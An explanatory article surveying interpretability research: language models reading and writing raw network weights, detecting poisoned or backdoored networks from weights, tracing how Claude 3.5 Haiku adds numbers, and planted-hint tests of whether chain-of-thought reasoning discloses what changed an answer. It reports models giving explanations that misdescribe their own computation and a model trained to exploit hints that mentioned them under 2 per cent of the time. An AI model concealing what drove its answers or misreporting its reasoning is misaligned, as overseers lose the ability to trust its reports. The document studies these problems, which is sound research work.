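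Some findings still hold after the comparison with random layers, but more weakly. Probes on Pythia-160m could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Most of this information was already in the embeddings, where the probes explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the probes still explained about 38 per cent. The last layers of the trained model did reliably better than the random ones, so training added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

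For a pruned circuit, the comparison would involve giving a sparse network random weights, pruning it for the same task and measuring the size of the resulting circuit. Drori points to earlier work in which similar searches found subnetworks that performed well on vision tasks inside random networks, so a random network might also yield a small circuit. The comparison would take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each model and task, so tuning 20 random networks equally carefully would take 5,120 jobs for a single task. Many other controls, such as shuffling the correct answers or randomising one layer, need much less computation.

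Comparison with a random network also misses some errors. The circuits that relied on the second person's gender might well have done better than a random network, since they used information that the trained model had. Their error showed up only on a new kind of sentence. In the example with two copies of X, only a change inside the network could distinguish between the explanations. Gao and colleagues did some checks of this kind, changing the activations of individual nodes to test their descriptions.

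When several explanations pass every available test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them as a group instead of presenting one as the answer. Repeating the search from different random starts is a simple way to look for other explanations. A single run of Drori's pruning could have produced a neat circuit based on the wrong person, and the error would not have been detectable from the circuit's size or loss.

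## Language models asked to read raw weights

The methods described so far turn weights into something a person can read. Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT took a more direct approach in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). They printed the weights of small networks as text, pasted them into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked what the networks had learned to do. They call this weight-space programming, and also use the term for repairing a network by changing its weights and for writing a new network without training.

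In the simplest experiment, a network with 17,253 weights plays a simplified arcade game on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra had to name the game from the weights, without a calculator or the ability to run code. It correctly answered "Breakout", with a stated confidence of 99 per cent. It also correctly named the other three games, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

### What Astra had to work with

In other experiments, Astra had much more help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement does not distinguish the two kinds of experiment, and sorts them by what Astra could use. The table follows that sorting, and some of its figures come from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), which repeats the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

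| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Printed weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | Printed weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 171,664 | Printed weights and a record of one failed run | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Name a text model's training language | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 |
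| Pick the more sycophantic of two Gemma 3 models | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same, seeing attention patterns | 270 million | Python and limited runs of the models | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Some of these successes are weaker than they look. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the last layer of an image generator connects its units directly to pixels, so the weights there already resemble pictures of the shape. Astra drew all three shapes as outlines, although the generators draw them filled in. Astra also chose the training languages from three candidates with a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. In the same text models, though, it picked out exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text, using a method published by Elhage and colleagues.

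### A repair that depended on running the model

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, tends to repeat itself when it reasons at length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. After Astra's edit, 33 per cent did.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, retrace how Astra found the edit. The prompt had already mentioned loops as a possible problem. Astra ran the model, confirmed the loops, and wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without. It computed the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of text, which gave a direction in the residual stream associated with looping. It then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers. The stream is 1,024 numbers wide, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024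 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to activation steering, an established technique for pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction.

The edit did not teach the model mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44 to 52 per cent with its long reasoning switched off, the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's best edit raised the score from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent.

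Very different edits also stop the loops. In Kundu's replication, Opus 5.5 raised the score to between 51 and 58 per cent by changing only the output end of the model. It rescaled the final normalisation, which evens out the next-token probabilities, and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes another edit, found by gradient descent, that changes 4,096 weights in the first three layers but leaves the activations pointing along Astra's direction almost as much as before. Astra's successful repair therefore confirms that looping was the problem, but not that Astra had found its cause.

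### The first layer as a map of the board

The game experiment is a cleaner test of reading weights, but the prompt gave Astra a lot of information. The network has five inputs for each grid cell, which the prompt identifies as the player's piece, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs feeds 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect a known cell and a known kind of object to a unit.

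Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a person could do the same task with three lines of code. The code squares the 32 weights leaving each input, adds them up and takes the square root. Colouring each cell by the result gives a heatmap for each kind of object. In the Breakout network, the map for the player's piece has a bright bottom row, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, the map for moving objects shows the maze. Goedecke expects most people could name at least three of the games from these maps, though one online commenter disagreed. Goedecke also grants that people could not do the sums without code.

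The maps exist because each training update changes a weight in proportion to the value of the input it multiplies. If the paddle never visits a cell, the input for that cell is always 0, so its weights stay at their small starting values. The first-layer weights therefore show where things appeared during training, and someone can read this from them without knowing how the network uses the information.

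*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, tested how well language models can do this. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys the map, both models did no better than chance, so their correct answers had depended on the weights. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80 per cent.

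The researchers also trained networks on three games of their own choosing and asked Astra about each network three times.

- In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine fixed holes, and the player hits one by walking to it and choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but its answers had the player collecting moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. It called the game Frogger all three times.
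- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets. In one attempt Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights although the player never left its row, and correctly suggested shooting. In the other two it took the targets for things to catch.

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a shorter time, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt. It was clearly reading the layout from the weights, but it mostly failed to work out the rules. Its one good inference about shooting shows that it could sometimes infer more than the layout.

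A language model can sometimes identify a network's game even when the network's input isn't a picture of the board. Kundu's networks took in the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout, and Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. However, researchers have published lists of which byte holds which object's position in many Atari games, and Kundu found that these lists mattered.

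### Networks that a model wrote itself

Networks written by a language model are much easier to read. Astra was given the source code of Breakout and a network of 20,486 weights, all set to zero, and filled in the weights in a single reply. Three attempts in the Turing study averaged 514, 550 and 307 points. Takehi and colleagues' network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this baseline was poorly tuned.

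Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two translations also agreed on the network's strategy, which ignores the bricks. Two units track the ball's direction. Four others calculate the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

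Knowledge of Breakout might have helped, but it can't explain the whole result, because the programs translated from a much worse network also matched its every move, including its mistakes. That network, written by the older Claude Opus 4.5, scores about 1 point.

Written networks are readable because the model decides what each unit should compute before setting any weights, then uses only the connections it needs. Astra's Breakout network has 815 nonzero weights and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer, while a network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights.

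The size of the weights matters too. Suppose a unit takes the ball's landing column minus the paddle's column, multiplies it by a weight, and passes the result through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. With a weight of 200, the unit gives 1 if the ball will land to the right, −1 if it will land to the left, and 0 if the paddle is already in place, a rule that fits on one line of a program. With a weight of 0.08, the median size in the PPO network, a gap of one column gives 0.08 and a gap of three gives 0.24. The move then depends on the sum of many such small contributions rather than on this unit alone.

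Gradient descent adjusts every weight whose change would slightly improve the score, without following a plan that the weights could record. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for giving each unit a separate function, so Gao and colleagues had to add that pressure by forcing most weights to zero.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found the same style in networks that several language models designed for 20 unpublished games. In these networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the networks "programs in network form". When the language models had to write weights for a fixed network instead, the best of them solved 56 per cent of new levels, while the strongest models' ordinary Python programs solved 97 to 100 per cent. Random changes to the written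 weights, as small as the first update of further training, destroyed most of the networks' success.

Language models are less good at writing a network's weights when no short program can do the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any images. The network classified 50 per cent of digits correctly on average, compared with 82 per cent for choosing the digit whose average picture best matches each image, and 97 per cent for a trained network of the same size. A language model had written every network in the translation tests, so those tests show that models can recover a program from weights that contain one, but not that trained networks contain such programs.

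### Familiar datasets as a source of answers

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, written as text. The model had to work out what the images showed without tools or the names of the dataset and its classes.

One dataset was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In its usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus 5.5 named the dataset with about 90 per cent confidence. It had found a real pattern in the last layer's weights, which separate the vehicle outputs from the animal ones.

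Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This label permutation doesn't change the network's accuracy or what it computes about an image. Opus 5.5 found the group of four in its new place but still said that the outputs followed the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for example taking automobile and truck for deer and horse. A reader who traced the network's features from the pixels to the outputs could have recognised vehicles under any numbering, so Opus 5.5 must have taken the names from its memory of CIFAR-10.

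When given shuffled weights, Opus 5.5 correctly reported that the two groups had disappeared and lowered its confidence to 45 per cent, but it still guessed CIFAR-10.

The most striking error involved a network that classified satellite images of six kinds of land with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5 described the images as CIFAR-10 animal photographs, with 70 per cent confidence. It had correctly found a feature for dark green that raises the score of output 4. The feature responds most strongly to trees, and output 4 is the class for trees, but Opus 5.5 labelled that output "frog".

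The language model's arithmetic was often impressive. It correctly estimated that one network had been stopped after about three training updates. It inferred this from batch normalisation, a step that keeps a running estimate of how much each activation varies. The estimate starts at 1, and each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value and adds 10 per cent of a new measurement. After three updates, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the starting value is left, so estimates close to 0.729 suggest three updates if the new measurements are small.

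Opus 5.5 worked out that a network trained on Japanese characters had seen grey images, although the prompt described them as colour. In a grey image the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so their weights receive identical updates. Any difference between those weights must come from their random starting values, which can't differ by more than 0.385, and no difference in this network was larger. But two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under that limit, so the evidence was weaker than it seemed. Opus 5.5 then wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits.

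Ahmed concludes that this kind of reading is "local arithmetic plus dataset priors". The model calculates something from weights near the input or output, then relies on its knowledge of a familiar dataset to interpret the result. In its answers, Opus 5.5 described reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the ones between.

Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, including the label permutation test, whose prompt encouraged the model to name a well-known dataset. A model's account of which layers it read is also weak evidence, for the same reason that any self-explanation is. Kundu's replication includes more attempts and supports the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 answered "English" all 15 times it was asked to name a text model's training language, although the models had learned Python, romanised Japanese and English. However, it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

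### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggest that language models could find hidden problems in a network without running it. A familiar dataset does not help with this. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters. In each pair, one model was clean and the other was poisoned so that a trigger word makes it write gibberish. Astra could open weight files but not run code.

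When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all ten attempts. Its evidence was that some special tokens that rarely occur in normal text still had their starting values in the clean model's embedding table but not in the poisoned model's. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary.

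When the poison came from a little extra training at the end, Astra was right seven times out of ten. Guessing would do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time. In a harder test, Astra had to pick which of two small sets of added weights made a model lie or run a scam. It was right 23 times out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well about 1 per cent of the time. Astra did not identify the trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any of these tests.

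### Recognising a network and running it

A month before the MIT post, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) trained a language model specifically to read weights. They fed the rows of each of a target network's matrices into a model with three billion parameters and first had it compute the target's output for a given input. The targets were one-layer transformers with only about 2,000 parameters.

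When the reader had to carry out a whole MLP step, its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent. The cause was a shortcut, since a classifier given only the residual stream, without the MLP's weights, also gets about 45 per cent. Kabra and colleagues then split the work into five passes, one for each matrix, and used ordinary code for the nonlinear steps and the normalisation. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99 per cent. So the reader could learn to multiply by a matrix it was shown, but could not chain several such steps without help.

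The researchers also trained an oracle to answer questions about harmless oddities in weights, such as neurons that never activate. They then tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Given one clean network and one with the most standard kind of backdoor, it would rate the second as more suspicious 93 per cent of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, the figure was 81 per cent. At a setting that catches 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also flags 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5 per cent of the networks it flagged would have one.

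This oracle did worse overall when it started from the model that had learned to simulate networks, falling from 81 per cent to 73. At least here, spotting unusual weights and carrying out a network's computation were largely separate skills.

General-purpose models also do better at recognition than at repair in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks that reorders and rotates the networks' internals so that memorised positions are useless. In the reading tasks, which include naming the game a network plays and finding particular attention heads, the models can analyse weights with code but cannot run the networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 for reading and Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. For repair they scored 0.57 and 0.40, although GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 tasks. In another group of tasks, models must distinguish edits that are difficult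 from edits that cannot work because the network never learned the necessary knowledge. The Claude models scored about 0.49 on these, roughly what guessing would give.

Language models can sometimes work out what a very small network computes, not just recognize it. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave Astra and Claude Fable a trained network of 253 weights that steers a tractor and told them what its inputs and outputs mean. Both correctly described what it computes. Oksanen also cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The networks in the game experiment are five times larger than that.

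Ahmed proposes a more direct test, giving a language model the weights and one specific input and asking for the network's exact output. Naming the game is much easier. Someone who knows that a network plays Breakout can guess that it usually moves the paddle towards the ball. To explain why it moved the paddle left on a particular board, they would have to follow that board's numbers through the layers to the score for "left".

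## How a model adds two numbers and how it says it does

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced single inputs, including the sum 36 + 59, through the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When they asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the carrying method that schools teach, but they had found that it added the numbers differently.

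### Two paths to 95

At the equals sign in "calc: 36+59=", two calculations run in parallel. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other calculation computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature, written _6 + _9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

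Later features combine the estimate of about 92 with the last digit, 5, to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The estimate can be a few units off without changing the answer. This description is simplified, since the model also has features of intermediate precision.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains why the model needs the lookup step. A feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two additions have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs have the same first numbers and the same second numbers. The feature must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2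 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. So no feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers.

The model also uses the _6 + _9 feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the feature helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model about its method in a separate conversation. The model first gave "95" as a one-word answer. When asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. The researchers also traced the one-word answer and found the same kinds of features as before.

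### How the researchers traced the sum

The trace is an attribution graph. To make it, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention shares and normalisation at their original values, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph, with a strength equal to the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the link. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give an arrow of strength 1.

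The full graph is too large to read, so a pruning procedure removes the parts with little influence on the output, and the researchers group similar features by hand. To label the features for addition, they plotted when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one position to another, and Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

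Since the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in the model itself. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, most of the last-digit path shut down, the features for the size of the sum were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98, which has the right last digit for two numbers ending in 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although two numbers ending in 6 would give a sum ending in 2, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

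These results are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit largely separately, but weaker evidence about how it combines them. The number ending in 8 that is closest to 92 is 88, not 98, so something besides the feature for "near 92" must have kept the answer in the nineties.

### Heuristics and clocks

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a mixture of partial results in the neurons of four open models. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Many of the neurons raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, and the correct answer scores highest because it fits many rules. On the sums a rule applied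 to, accuracy was about 95 per cent, and removing that rule's neurons lowered it by an average of 29 points. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the activations for numbers in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, lie close to a helix. Each number has a position along a line and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on these circles, like turning the hand of a clock.

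On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle could give the whole answer if the model read it precisely, but a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles that repeat more often correct this error by determining the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

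To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then substituted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the logit of the right answer by 8.3, and activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.2. But the researchers could not find how the model combines two angles. One way uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

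where a and b are the two angles, but they did not manage to isolate these products in the network. The evidence for the clock was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use other methods too.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models does not explain why their accounts differ. Much of the difference is in what each account describes. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 implements a rule in one account and reads a position on a clock in the other. The teams' real disagreement is over whether the neurons are a loose collection of rules or parts of one organised calculation.

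*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons and circles together in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, lowered addition accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86. The 28 neurons form groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Within a group, each neuron pushes in its own direction on a circle, and together they point to the sum.

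The same neurons help answer "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time.

So each neuron resembles a heuristic on its own, but together the neurons work like clocks. This suggests that the model adds by an organised calculation, at least in one layer of one model. The neurons may also help account for the missing products, because each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading tracked the starting month, weekday or hour and the other tracked how far to count on. For plain addition, though, both readings in every neuron depended on both numbers.

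The clocks are not a complete account either, because some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, don't fit a repeating pattern. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a label like "addition" suggests one self-contained mechanism, when researchers have found several that interact.

### Could the graph have missed a carry?

The graph for 36 + 59 contains no carrying step, but cross-layer transcoders can leave steps out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows this on a toy network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly using only first-layer features, which wrote the final answer directly. Someone reading the transcoder's circuit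 would conclude that the network needs only one step, although disabling the second-layer neuron stops the network from computing the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it increases a lot when another feature activates in a later layer, but only a little when an early feature that is already active also writes to later layers. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that using a separate transcoder for each layer sometimes leads to a very different explanation of the same behaviour.

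A transcoder can also add a mechanism that the original layer lacks. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one list made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that list, although the original layer treated it like any other. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, but does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models.

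To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku might detect in one layer that 6 + 9 is more than 9 and add ten to its estimate in a later layer. A transcoder could leave out the first step and link the two numbers directly to "near 92". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shortens paths. In one of their examples, the average path has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

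The experiment that produced 98 doesn't rule out a carry, because 9 + 9 is 18 and carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 in the journal citation, which changed 1995 to 1998, but this doesn't rule out a carry either, for the same reason.

A better test would start from a sum with no carry, such as 34 + 51 = 85, and replace the lookup feature for _4 + _1 with the one for _9 + _9. If the model carries, it would write 8, carry 1 and answer 98. If it instead combines a separate estimate of the sum with the last digit, it should answer 88, the number ending in 8 closest to 85.

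### Errors that would separate the methods

Researchers can also distinguish the methods by a model's mistakes, without a transcoder. A model that answered 85 to 36 + 59 might have failed to carry, or it might have found the right last digit but estimated the size poorly. Telling these apart would take many errors and the sums on which they occurred. The table gives the patterns of error to expect for two-digit numbers.

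| What goes wrong | Typical error | Where it should occur | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets to carry | 10 too low | Only where the last digits add up to 10 or more | 36 + 59 = 85 |
| The model judges the carry from a rough total of the last digits | 10 too low or too high | Mostly where they add up to 9 or 10 | 36 + 54 = 80 |
| The model misjudges the size of the whole sum | 10 too low or too high | Whatever the last digits are | 31 + 52 = 93 |

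Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the first pattern in GPT-J, which gets 19.5 per cent of two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. If forgotten carries were responsible, the answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from sums with a carry, but they were not significantly more likely to involve a carry than other errors were.

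The researchers instead trace these errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer. GPT-J gives high scores to numbers 10 away from the right answer, because they have the same last digit, and slightly favours smaller numbers. This fits what we would expect if GPT-J misjudged the size of the whole sum. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that GPT-J never drops a carry, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may make different errors.

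Errors on longer numbers look more like misjudged carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) defines a "close carry error" as a digit that is one too high when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to 10. Someone who forgot to carry would be as likely to do so when the column adds up to 18 as when it adds up to 10. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that earlier research found addition errors clustered tightly around carry boundaries, but its own experiments found no such clustering in multiplication.

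*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined a model's activations when it made such errors. In some errors, a probe could still read the correct total of the column's own digits, so only the carry seemed to be wrong. The activations for these errors were close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while those for other errors were more scattered.

Probes may be able to read a carry from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to add. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried two methods of changing the carries, using sums where reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method changed the answer as predicted in only 8 of 64 sums, and the other never did. This doesn't show that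 the model doesn't use the carry, because Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may spread the carry over many activations.

### What the model's description got right

Lindsey and colleagues see the reply about carrying as a simple case of a model having an ability without insight into it. Training adjusted the model's weights until it could add, and separately taught it to imitate the explanations of addition in its training text.

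Whether the description was false depends on which question the model was answering. If "how did you get that?" is taken literally, it is a question about what the model had just done, and the reply is wrong about the steps, assuming the graph didn't miss a carry. But a teacher might ask a pupil the same question to see a method that leads to 95. The reply is a sound justification in that sense, because every step is correct.

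The wording alone doesn't show which question the model was answering. Researchers could make the question clearer by asking which intermediate results the model used and saying that the school method might not be among them. If the model still described carrying, there would be stronger evidence that its report was false. If a newer model described two parallel paths instead, that could be because its training text included the 2025 research.

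The reply is partly right even as a report of what happened. It is right about which answer goes with each pair of numbers, because carrying and the parallel paths both give 95. It is also right that the model combines 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But according to the graph, it is wrong about the order of the steps, because the model does not wait for a carried 1 before working on the tens.

Knowing that the model is adding is enough to predict every correct answer, but predicting its mistakes requires knowing the steps it uses. Someone who believed the model's reply would look for forgotten carries. They might also expect the model to handle numbers of any length, since carrying needs only one-digit sums, one column at a time. Combining an estimate with a last digit doesn't extend so easily to longer numbers. For a ten-digit sum, the estimate would have to be within five of the right answer,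 which is almost exact already.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already answered 95 when it wrote about carrying the 1, so the written carry can't have contributed to that answer. If the model had written its explanation before answering, later steps could have used the carried 1 from the text, and the explanation might have been more accurate. Dalton tested whether Olmo-3-7B uses written carries in this way by blocking the model's attention to parts of its written working. In the final version of the model, blocking statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did.

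## Tests of whether stated reasons match what changed the answer

When Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, researchers could compare its account with a trace of the calculation. Most questions have no such trace, but a researcher can still change the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation reflects the change.

### Planting a hint

In the planted-hint test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with a cue towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model answered B the first time and C the second, they conclude that the cue moved the answer. They then read the explanation, usually the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The result is

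disclosure rate = (moved answers whose explanation mentions the cue) / (all moved answers).

Suppose a cue changes 40 of 200 answers, and 10 of the explanations for those 40 mention it. The disclosure rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes the other 160 answers because the cue didn't change them, so their explanations had no effect to disclose.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers to worked examples. The cues regularly shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. According to a forum essay critical of this literature, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the result rules out a simple chain in which the question leads to the written reasoning and the reasoning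 alone leads to the answer.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, a model rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to use them much more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

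### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how disclosure was judged. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

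| Hint towards the wrong option | Disclosed, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, judged by keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

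The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second. The keyword method counted any reasoning with a phrase like "the professor believes", and passed only unclear cases to the panel. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but argues for the option on other grounds can therefore pass the keyword check and fail Claude Sonnet 4's.

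For the same reason, these higher rates are not good evidence that models have improved since 2025. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

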